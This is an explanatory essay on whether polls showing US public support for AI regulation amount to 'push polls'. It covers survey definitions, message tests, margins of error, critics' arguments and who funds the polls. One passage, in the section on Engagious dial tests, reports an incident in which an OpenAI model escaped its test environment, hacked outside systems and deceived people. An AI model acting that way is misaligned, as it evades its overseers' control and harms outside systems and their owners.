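# Are polls showing public support for AI regulation and a pause "push polls"?

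## What is a push poll, and how does it differ from a poll with slanted questions?

Since 2023, organisations that worry about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have commissioned many polls on how governments should treat the technology. Most cover the United States, and most report large majorities for regulation. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US advocacy group founded in 2023, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Critics say sponsors design these polls to produce such results. Some also doubt that the public's distrust of AI is authentic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, argued that a $1 billion network of wealthy donors had manufactured it, Fortune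 (2025) reported.

People on both sides of the AI regulation debate have used the label "push poll." The American Prospect reported that in August 2024, when California's legislature was debating an AI safety bill, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, complained of a manipulative "push poll question" in a survey for the state Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Wiener was objecting to slanted wording, but professional pollsters use the term for a campaign tactic that involves no real poll.

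### The professional definition

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for survey researchers in the United States, published a statement on push polls in 2007 and updated it in 2015. It defines them as phone calls in which campaigners pose as researchers to change many people's votes, not to measure their opinions. By this definition, a push poll is a kind of telemarketing. AAPOR condemns push polls because the callers exploit people's trust in research, and because voters who feel tricked become less willing to answer real surveys.

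Someone who answers a push poll call can notice several warning signs. The caller asks only one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue, and describes it in uniformly harsh (sometimes uniformly glowing) terms. The caller gives no organisation's name, or a false one, and dodges questions about the survey. A journalist can also check how many people were called and how they were chosen, because push pollsters call very many people, sometimes many thousands, and do not draw a random sample. A checklist from a course that Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, developed with AAPOR adds that push pollsters ask for no demographic information and rarely, if ever, report results. According to Ballotpedia's *Push polling*, nobody collects and analyses the answers afterwards. This is probably the most telling sign, because measuring opinion requires collecting and analysing the answers.

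A hidden sponsor is not strong evidence of a push poll. AAPOR notes that legitimate firms often withhold the client's name, since respondents who know who is paying may answer differently. An honest interviewer does disclose which call centre is making the call. A Monmouth University pollster who examined one campaign survey, and thought it well made, had to confirm the sponsor through an internet search and official campaign spending reports.

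The number of calls is a better guide. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) describes a case in Virginia, where Danica Roem, a transgender Democrat running for the state legislature, complained of an "anti-transgender robo push poll". The conservative American Principles Project had paid for a survey of 341 likely voters, which included six questions about positions the group attributed to Roem and whether they made respondents more or less likely to support her. Past turnout in the district ranged from about 10,000 to over 35,000, so the survey reached between 1% and 3% of the electorate, too few to spread a smear effectively. The callers also reached several of Roem's supporters, whom a persuasion campaign would have skipped, and the sponsor released the results.

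The confusion persists partly because pollsters themselves have not always kept to the definition. Associations of political consultants and survey researchers condemned push polls in 1995 and 1996. Yet in 2005 a newspaper reported that the head of a respected Republican polling firm had used the term "push polling" for ordinary tests of a candidate's messages, which members of AAPOR's mailing list (2005) noted with some dismay. The Insights Association's *Push polls* recommends "deceptive persuasion calls" as a clearer name. According to the Center for Politics, the professional bodies routinely receive complaints about push polls that turn out to concern message tests.

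### Message tests, advocacy polls and leading questions

To distinguish the terms, suppose Congress is considering a bill that would require companies to get a licence before training their largest AI models.

In a push poll on this bill, callers might ring 60,000 homes a week before an election and ask whether people would still vote for their senator if they knew that the senator wanted to let companies build machines that could kill their families. The callers would then hang up without recording the answers.

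In a message test, a campaign in favour of the bill surveys 800 voters to find out which arguments work. It asks for their view of the bill, reads them several arguments for and against, and then asks again. Marshall (2019), in *Forecasting Issue Elections through Message Testing*, calls the first question "uninformed" and the repeated one "informed". He collected 39 such polls that the US tobacco industry had commissioned before 20 state and local votes on tobacco control between 1978 and 2002. The industry's pollsters asked an average of 14.5 pro-industry questions and 5.3 pro-control questions per poll. Between the uninformed and informed questions, support for tobacco control fell by an average of 9.2 points and support for the industry's side rose by 8.4. The size of the shift did not depend on the number of pro-industry questions or on the ratio of pro-industry to pro-control questions.

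Despite these shifts, the informed answer predicted the tobacco-control side's eventual vote more accurately than the uninformed answer in 74% of the polls, probably because voters in a real campaign also heard the industry's arguments. But it measures what people think after hearing a particular set of arguments, so a sponsor who publishes it as the public's existing opinion is misusing it.

Researchers have also run message tests on AI, some of them openly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents to find out what would mobilise them. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Engagious (2026) tested descriptions of future AI harms alongside proposed government measures. In the first round of that research, respondents supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic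 risks.

AAPOR accepts message tests as legitimate research, even when they sound like campaign advertisements, but holds them to the same ethical standards as other polls, including those on false or misleading statements. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology-policy think tank ITIF objected to a Blue Rose Research survey that tested a political advertisement in which AI was "projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years. ITIF could find no credible basis for the figure. If ITIF is right, the survey has a serious ethical fault, but it is still a message test and not a push poll.

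An advocacy poll is a real sample survey whose sponsor wants a particular policy and intends to publicise the results. It is meant to persuade the people who read those results, whereas a push poll is meant to persuade the people called. In the invented case, a group that favours licences surveys 1,000 adults, finds 70% support and sends a press release to every Senate office. AIPI's *New Polling* (2026) is an actual example. It reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races prefer guardrails on AI to no regulation, describes AIPI's mission as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need" for oversight, and quotes an official of AIPI's sister lobbying organisation calling for legislation.

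A sponsor with a declared position can still try to ask fair questions. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) had publicly warned against preemption, the proposal that federal law should override state AI laws, before it commissioned a survey on AI policy. It says it worded every question as neutrally as it could, and several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. Such complaints would be surprising if the questionnaire had been written to provoke hostility to AI, though they do not prove that the wording was neutral.

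Leading wording is a flaw in an individual question, and any of these surveys may contain it. "Do you support common-sense safety checks on AI that terrorists could use to build weapons?" encourages respondents to say yes. "Do you support or oppose requiring a licence to train the largest AI models?" is much less leading. The answer options can also be slanted, as can the preamble, which is the description or arguments that respondents read before the question. A long preamble can still be balanced. For example, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a 20-minute questionnaire that gave respondents background information and arguments for and against each AI policy.

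### How an online poll is made

AAPOR wrote its warning signs with telephones in mind, but most surveys about AI now take place online. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that 91% of the surveys in a database of mostly academic surveys from 2014 to 2023 were online. Among the 112 with reported sampling methods, only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Another 39% used quotas or adjustments to make an online sample more representative, and 43% did neither.

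Pollsters usually find respondents through an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster invites panel members, asks for details such as their age and education, and then asks the questions about AI. Because the people who respond never match the population exactly, the pollster weights the answers. If people without a degree make up 30% of voters but 20% of the sample, each of them counts as 1.5 people and everyone else counts as slightly less than one. The pollster then publishes a topline, a list of the questions with the overall percentage for each answer.

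AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), the source of the 86% figure, follows this pattern. AIPI recruited likely voters through web panels over two days in June 2026. It weighted them by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether they passed attention checks, which are meant to catch people who click without reading. The topline is 13 pages long and opens with demographic questions. A pollster who only wanted to spread a claim would not need any of this.

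### What the margin of error covers

Weighting has a price. When some respondents count for much more than others, the result depends on fewer people than the headline sample suggests. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, takes this into account:

margin = 1.96 × √( D · p(1−p) / n )

Here n is the number of respondents, p is the share who gave a certain answer, and D is the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance. A common approximation is D = 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Dividing n by D gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision. Pollsters normally quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest.

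YouGov used this approximation in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a survey of 1,136 voters. The weights ranged from 0.35 to 3.5, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.37. That makes D about 1.14 and the margin of error ±3.1 points, which matches the published figure.

AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), a poll of 1,000 Californians, shows a much larger effect. With D = 1, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about ±3.1 points, but AIPI published ±5.2. The published margin is about 1.68 times as large, and squaring that ratio gives a D of about 2.8. The poll was therefore about as precise as one with 355 equally weighted respondents. These figures are inferred from the published margin because the topline does not list the weights, and they assume that AIPI calculated the margin in the standard way.

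The same arithmetic applies to other AI polls. The table adds *AI Principles* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the institute published. It also adds YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), and a poll that Bold Decision (2024) conducted for the California Chamber of Commerce.

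| Poll | Respondents | Published margin | D | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, California, July 2024 | 1,000 | ±5.2 | 2.8 | 355 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | ±4.7 | 2.3 | 435 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.8 | 544 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,122 | ±3.9 | 1.8 | 631 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±3.48 | 1.67 (published) | 790 |
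| Bold Decision, August 2024 | 1,005 | ±3.09 | 1.0 | 1,005 |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

A narrower margin of error does not always mean a better poll. Bryson Gillette weighted its sample but published the margin for an unweighted sample, so the true margin must be somewhat wider. AIPI's margins look worse partly because they appear to include the effect of weighting.

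More importantly, the margin of error covers only chance variation from one sample to the next. In the note to its 2024 survey for Economic Security Project Action, YouGov warns that the figure leaves out other errors, including bias in who joins a panel. It also leaves out the effects of question wording. For AIPI's 86%, the formula gives about ±2.9 points, so another sample recruited the same way and asked the same question would probably produce a similar number, but a different question might not. In August 2024, polls of Californians about the same bill put support at 28% and 65%, a gap far larger than any margin in the table. The margin also doesn't measure how many respondents had an opinion on the subject before the pollster asked.

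### Four separate claims

Someone who calls an AI survey a push poll may be making any of four accusations. Each requires different evidence, and one can be true of a poll without the others being true.

1. The poll is a disguised campaign, and its makers contacted people in order to persuade them. The number of people contacted, the demographic questions and the existence of a topline are usually enough to decide this.
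2. The wording is slanted, so that support comes out higher than it would with a fairer question. Reading the questionnaire can raise the suspicion. Measuring the effect takes an experiment in which random halves of a sample receive different wordings, or at least a comparison with other polls on the same policy.
3. The sponsor publishes only favourable results. Anyone can compare a press release with the full topline. Dreksler and colleagues give an example of what selective quotation can hide: in a British survey, 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits, but the largest group, 43%, thought the two were equal. Polls that a sponsor never released at all are much harder to detect.
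4. The funder's interest explains the result. Showing that the funder wanted a majority is not enough. The claim predicts that pollsters with no stake in the issue, asking about the same policies, will fail to find one.

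## Who makes the accusation, and what do they say?

The best-known critics seldom target a particular opinion poll. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, object mainly to message tests. David Sacks says donors' money changed what Americans think, which is a separate issue from how pollsters ask about it. Only ITIF attacks the questions in a published survey. Blue Rose Research, which ran that survey, is a Democratic research firm, not an AI safety group.

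The phrase "push poll" does not appear in Ng's letter, ITIF's article or Fortune's account of what Sacks wrote. Published examples of anyone applying it to AIPI or a similar group are hard to find, although critics may well use it in conversation and on social media. The best-documented use in the AI debate is by Senator Wiener, who applied it to a survey conducted for opponents of his bill.

### Weiss-Blatt and the "AI Panic Campaign"

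In 2023 Weiss-Blatt published two long posts titled "The AI Panic Campaign". The newsletter Ben's Bites summarised her argument in *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, warning readers that the summary might be biased. She named two small organisations, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. They surveyed people to learn which descriptions of AI best convinced them that it would cause human extinction, and compared the results by age, gender and party. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. Weiss-Blatt believes the groups wanted to create a sense of imminent threat in the media and then propose policies to governments, such as a ban on training AI systems above a certain amount of computing power.

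Weiss-Blatt has maintained this position. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary, she wrote of a "well-oiled machine" behind the panic. Her most specific statement about testing is in an April 2024 article, where she wrote that safety organisations constantly examine how to target messages about extinction and a moratorium by party, age, gender, education, field of work and place of residence.

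The organisations did this work openly. In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org* (2023), the Campaign's founder, Nik Samoylov, told supporters that he was concentrating on message testing that month. He wanted to produce a handbook on how to communicate existential risk and call for a moratorium on AI progress. Supporters could add their own narratives, and surveys would measure which ones convinced people that a moratorium was necessary. The Campaign had also surveyed people's reactions to billboards and was running a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* is equally open about its purpose. The group considers it imperative to educate the public about the danger, so it surveyed Americans and Dutch people to find out whether existing news articles and videos raised their awareness.

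Weiss-Blatt is therefore right about the purpose of these surveys. Her accusation is closest to the first of the four, disguised campaigning, but doesn't quite fit it, because these groups used surveys to choose messages for a later campaign, not to persuade the people surveyed. In Ben's Bites' summary of her argument, she also doesn't accuse either group of passing off the answers people gave after reading alarming material as the public's existing opinion.

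She has a similar complaint about a survey of experts, in which the research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers for forecasts, including the chance that AI leads to human extinction. Podm8's *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiss-Blatt, lists criticism of that survey next to criticism of the money behind safety organisations. A sceptic can ask the same things about it as about an opinion poll, such as which researchers chose to answer and how the questions described the risk. But even a badly skewed sample of researchers would not change any estimate of how many voters want regulation. It could matter indirectly if a pollster told respondents what the researchers had said before asking for their views, because the expert survey's flaws would then carry over into the poll.

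### Ng's objection to changing the message

*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) criticises organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". Ng says he respects people who honestly worry about extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. By his account of a large study by an unnamed UK group, the extinction message largely failed, while AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage resonated better. He adds that job loss and harm to children also move people to act. He expects a flood of such messages to produce bad laws, as fear of nuclear power did. He supports a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state limits on AI development. He also accuses large AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to block open-source competitors.

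The UK group is almost certainly Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements. Ng credits the *AI Panic* blog with alerting him to the study. Reletter's directory entry for that newsletter, *AI PANIC*, lists a spring 2026 issue about a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* Social Change Lab ran a trial on this subject in March 2026, and its results match Ng's description of the extinction and environmental messages.

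The Lab had explained its aims in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its fundraising page on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The Lab said polls consistently showed majorities in favour of stronger regulation, but there were no mass demonstrations and little pressure on politicians, which it called a "mobilization gap". It asked for $52,750 to run experiments, study earlier movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and interview campaigners. It promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

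*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports the results of a randomised trial whose plan the Lab registered in advance. The trial had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored highest on the index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. (The index appears to rank the harms against each other, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act.) Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

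An American test in October 2025 had already put extinction last, using a different method. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three co-authors wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Researchers call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, the score of a message is

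score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A message they chose as most compelling 1,050 times and least compelling 700 times would score 0.10. A score of zero means they chose the message as most and least compelling equally often.

Jobs had the highest average score, and scores varied least among the messages about children. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also few to judge a theme by. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality pulled down the mental health average.

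MaxDiff's more important limitation for the dispute about polls is that respondents must choose a best message from every set of four, even if none of the four appeals to them. The method can show that a message about jobs does better than one about extinction, but not that either would change anyone's mind about a law.

Trippenbach and his co-authors recommend campaigning on everyday themes such as jobs because these could create "policy demand" for measures against AI risk in general. The founder who wrote the forum post similarly argues that "narrow harms open wide doors", but insists that the larger risks remain important. Ng has therefore described the strategy accurately, though a person can sincerely worry about both jobs and extinction. The charge of insincerity is strongest against a campaign that repeats a claim about jobs or water use that it does not believe, or hides the main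 purpose of its proposed law. Neither study provides evidence of either practice.

Organisations other than safety groups also test messages. In *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK*, a report from the consultancy Teneo, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) used a randomised trial to find out which arguments about AI shift British attitudes. They surveyed 2,004 adults and polled 102 Members of Parliament.

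### Do tested messages mean rigged polls?

Ng does not dispute any published figure for public support. His letter alone does not establish that safety groups rig their opinion polls. That conclusion would also require evidence that the winning phrases appear in the polls' questions or preambles, and that support falls when a pollster removes them.

The people who run the tests do not seem to think they need them to get majority support. Trippenbach and his co-authors start from the position that the public broadly favours strong regulation, as does Social Change Lab in its proposal. Both groups worry that supporters do little to bring it about. Trippenbach and his co-authors also point out that AI matters less to people than other issues do. In surveys that the Seismic Foundation ran in five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.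 The tests are meant to find ways to get existing supporters to sign petitions and call their representatives. The testers could be wrong about how much support exists, especially if they relied on slanted polls.

The focus groups that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026 are more directly relevant. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, each with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how much they like each sentence. The first script justified fear of catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

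Between the rounds, details emerged of what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story. Most participants had not heard it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as far-fetched. The executives' warnings had not had that effect. This result complicates the finding that extinction messages fail, because the Seismic and Social Change Lab tests both came before the incident.

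Participants' support for the six proposed policies did not depend on worry about catastrophe, which suggests that fear of extinction does not explain the majorities in polls. This evidence is weak because focus groups are small and are not random samples, the participants had heard about harm to jobs and children as well as catastrophe, and Engagious does not name its client. The company also tested an optimistic script against regulation, but it says that script contained many weak arguments, so the comparison was uneven.

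One finding helps the critics' case. Conservatives in both rounds were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy. A pollster who knows this can get a higher number by asking about a kill switch than about regulation. Both questions may be fair, but a press release that reports support for a kill switch as support for regulation in general would mislead.

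Extinction messages could still inflate a poll even though they do badly in tests. Seismic and Social Change Lab measured what makes people act, and clicking "support" in an opinion poll takes much less motivation. The forum post also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe. A preamble on the subject could therefore shift answers among people who would never sign a petition about it. A message test designed for another purpose can't show whether this happens in a given poll.

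### ITIF's case against Blue Rose

In March 2026, ITIF made the most detailed criticism of a questionnaire, the one behind Blue Rose Research's report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. One question made respondents choose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Someone who expects AI to raise wages, or who wants both incentives and help for workers, has no good answer. ITIF also objects to a statement about an economy "already rigged for the elite", which 64% of respondents agreed with. It argues that Blue Rose built the conclusion into the wording and then reported the agreement as confirmation.

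These are accusations of slanted wording, the second of the four claims, and the objection to the forced choice is good. But ITIF does not measure how much the wording mattered. Most people might still choose workers over companies if the question were fairer, though by a smaller margin.

ITIF also makes a version of the third claim, that the sponsor publicises only the results that suit it. Blue Rose led with the finding that 69% of Americans think a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. It gave less prominence to an almost even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. But ITIF found the second result in Blue Rose's own report, so the complaint is about emphasis rather than suppression. The two figures also measure different things, since a person can be hopeful about AI in general and still expect a superintelligent system to do harm.

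The report's last slide identifies the AI rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats, and ITIF calls the whole exercise "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". That seems a fair description of the advertisement test at the end, but we can infer little from it about AIPI or the Future of Life Institute, which have different aims and write their own questions. ITIF's position is also much milder than Sacks's. It accepts that the underlying anxieties about AI are real and says fears about displaced workers deserve serious attention.

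### Sacks and the manufactured public

Sacks goes further than the others because he doubts that the public's opinion is genuine, not just that the polls are sound. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's claim that money from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

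Sacks's argument resembles the fourth accusation, that the funder's interest explains the result, but it leads to the opposite prediction. If donors had changed people's minds, every competent pollster would find the distrust, whereas if they had only bought favourable polls, pollsters with no stake in the issue would not find it. Someone who accepts his argument therefore has no reason to call the polls fake, and Sacks relies on a poll to show that the distrust exists.

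The comparison with China is weaker evidence than he suggests. The two countries differ in their governments, media, recent economic growth and how freely people criticise official priorities to a pollster, and any of these could account for part of the 44-point gap. A better test would track American opinion as the spending grew, or compare countries that are otherwise alike. The Seismic Foundation's five-country survey is a start on such a comparison, although its sponsor has a stake in the issue. Only 31% of respondents across the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so doubt is not confined to Americans.

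The trend does not support Sacks either. Trippenbach and his co-authors report that about 60% of people were worried about losing control of AI and that the share had held steady. In the forum post, which also cites Seismic, concern about loss of control falls from 67% to 36% in two years. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither shows the rise that a successful campaign about extinction should have produced. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news spread of suicides linked to chatbots.

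Sacks has a point about the persuasion effort. Weiss-Blatt, whose map of several hundred organisations he cited, reports that Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to another channel, Rational Animations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described safety groups recruiting content creators to spread warnings about AI, though by then surveys already showed that most Americans supported government rules. Some of this material probably persuades the people who see it, as experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest. But the $1 billion figure is a poor guide to the scale of the persuasion effort, because it covers all the donors' efforts to study or reduce existential risk, not just publicity.

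Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concerns. It added that much of its funding promotes scientific and technological progress. This reply addresses the portrayal of its motives, but not whether its grants changed public opinion.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement to which many of these donors belong, disputed the causal claim. He called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest, and pointed out that a risk does not become less serious because rich people worry about it. His best argument was that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. A University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States supports him.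 Most respondents worried far more about immediate harms than about distant, existential ones, according to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025).

People have since gained reasons for concern that have nothing to do with donors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* argues that as models became more capable and dangerous, more federal agencies and administration officials came to share the fears Sacks had dismissed.

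Adelstein's argument has become harder to use, though. He made it in a Fortune article dated 10 November 2025, the same date as the Seismic paper, which advised campaigners to talk about jobs and children. To the extent that safety groups have followed that advice, worry about jobs is no longer clear evidence that the public made up its own mind.

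## Who paid for the polls, and does the funder predict the result?

The largest known donors to AIPI and the Future of Life Institute, which publish many of the disputed polls, are Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Sacks's account of the donors focuses instead on Open Philanthropy.

### AIPI's donors and aims

Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that anonymous donors from the technology and finance industry paid for AIPI's launch in August 2023. AIPI's founder, Daniel Colson, had earlier started a cryptocurrency company and helped lead a project to set up effective altruism groups at every college, though by then he was trying to distance himself from the movement. Within two months, Axios, Vox and many other outlets had covered AIPI's research and polling.

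Since then, most of AIPI's traceable money has come from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for him. SFF (2023) announced no grant to AIPI for the second half of 2023. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $142,000 for AIPI, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,635,000. Both name Tallinn as the source. SFF planned to announce its next main round in September 2026, so AIPI may since have received more.

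The 2025 grant was larger than AIPI's total charitable spending that year, which AIPI put at $1.12 million in a fundraising appeal on Manifund. The appeal mentions "approximately $2.3M" from the fund over 12 months, but the two grants it itemises add up to $1.635 million, which matches the fund's own figure. AIPI wanted $3.87 million for 2026, about a quarter of it for polling, research, events and meetings combined, so the polls alone would cost less than $1 million.

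Tallinn invested early in the AI company DeepMind, and Fortune (2020) reported that this experience first made him fear that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. Evaluators help him choose grants by estimating how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. A computer then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. The grants to AIPI are for general support, so he did not pay for any particular poll. He didn't need to, because a donor can get the research he hopes for by choosing people who agree with him, and Colson was already focused on superintelligence when he founded AIPI.

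AIPI is open about what its polls are for. It says in a September 2024 press release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, that the AI field lacks an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" and that it will fill the role. It wants to channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also plans to use polling to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI policy. A group that tries to shape opinion has a conflict of interest when it measures that opinion, however carefully it does so. A poll showing that voters had lost interest in AI safety would undermine its lobbying and fundraising.

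### Other groups that fear catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute depends much less on pleasing its current donors. According to its *Finances* page, its largest donor by far is Buterin, who made an unconditional gift in 2021 and has no role in decisions. Part of that gift serves as an endowment. An earlier version of the page puts income from individual and new donors in 2024 at only $85,000, against spending of about $17 million. Elon Musk paid for the institute's first grant programme, but the institute now refuses money from large technology companies and from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

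Tallinn also has a say at the institute. The earlier version stated that donors did not influence the institute's positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", who has sat on its board since it began. The current version describes him as one of five directors, all subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy. Open Philanthropy has given the institute $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, which is small compared with the institute's spending in a single year.

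Tallinn also supports the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit. It received $600,000 in the 2023 round and was recommended for $1,621,000 in 2024 and $772,000 in 2025, almost $3 million in total. He sat on the parent organisation's board, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). Sacks's account fits better here, because Matsakis names Open Philanthropy as a funder of the parent. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, was also in the 2023 round, with $179,000 from Tallinn and $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute.

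ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, discloses the least. Its *About Us* page names no donors, and its US branch is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can lobby and doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Germany requires lobbyists to disclose more, and in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026) the US branch reports one large donation for February to December 2025, between €110,001 and €120,000, from an entity called Secure Future Research. It isn't clear from the name whose money it was. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, explains ControlAI's strategy and lists polls among the ways the public influences governments, so the group has a clear use for favourable results.

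### Sponsors with other motives

Some sponsors would probably want rules for AI even if nobody worried about extinction. Economic Security Project Action campaigns on inequality and corporate power, Common Sense Media on children's use of technology, and the Institute for Family Studies on marriage and family life.

These groups do work with the others. The Institute for Family Studies and the Economic Security Project both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, as did the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and several trade unions. Their shared position isn't evidence of shared funding, but it does limit what their polls can prove. If the Institute for Family Studies finds a majority for regulation, that counts against the idea that only polls funded by donors who fear extinction can find one. It is little evidence of whether advocacy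 groups in general get higher numbers, because the Institute for Family Studies is one too.

### Where a sponsor can affect the result

In the earlier made-up example, a bill would require a license to train the largest AI models. A group that supports the bill hires a polling firm to survey 1,000 adults.

The group first influences the poll by choosing its topics. It can ask about licences, off switches and liability for harm, and never ask whether people would accept slower medical research in return. Each answer may be accurate even if the poll as a whole is one-sided. The polling firm can do little about this, since the client is paying for answers to its own questions.

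The client usually also drafts the wording and any preamble. A careful firm can refuse a false statement or suggest a more balanced one, but it has less reason to reject a question that is accurate but one-sided. Question order matters too, because respondents who have just answered three questions about AI-designed viruses may look at a licence differently from those who have just answered three about cancer treatments. If the client agrees, the firm can randomise the order or put the general question first.

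A hired firm has the most control over the sample. It supplies the panel, sets the quotas and calculates the weights, which makes it hard for a client to fill the survey with people who already agree with it. The client still decides whether to survey adults, registered voters or likely voters. AIPI's September 2024 release describes "online web panels" and names no outside firm, so readers have to rely on AIPI for the sample as well as the questions.

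The group could easily exploit timing by polling the week after an AI system hacks a hospital, then quoting the result a year later without mentioning the hack. Anyone who checked the dates on the topline could discover this.

After the survey, the client decides what to release. A polling firm can insist that anyone who quotes a result also publish the question, but it usually can't make a client publish results the client dislikes. The client also writes the headline, which is all that many journalists read, and may turn 70% support for a licence into "seven in ten demand action on killer AI".

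The phrase "a YouGov poll" is ambiguous because YouGov runs its own surveys, such as its August 2025 AI survey, and also sells surveys to clients, such as the 2024 one for Economic Security Project Action. That survey was an omnibus, in which several clients can buy questions. YouGov recruits and weights the respondents in both cases, so a reader needs to know whether there was a client, and which one, to know who chose the questions.

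### The rival polls in New York

The early 2026 race for New York's 12th congressional district allows a rare comparison between opposing sponsors who measured the same thing. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who wrote an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over his candidacy.

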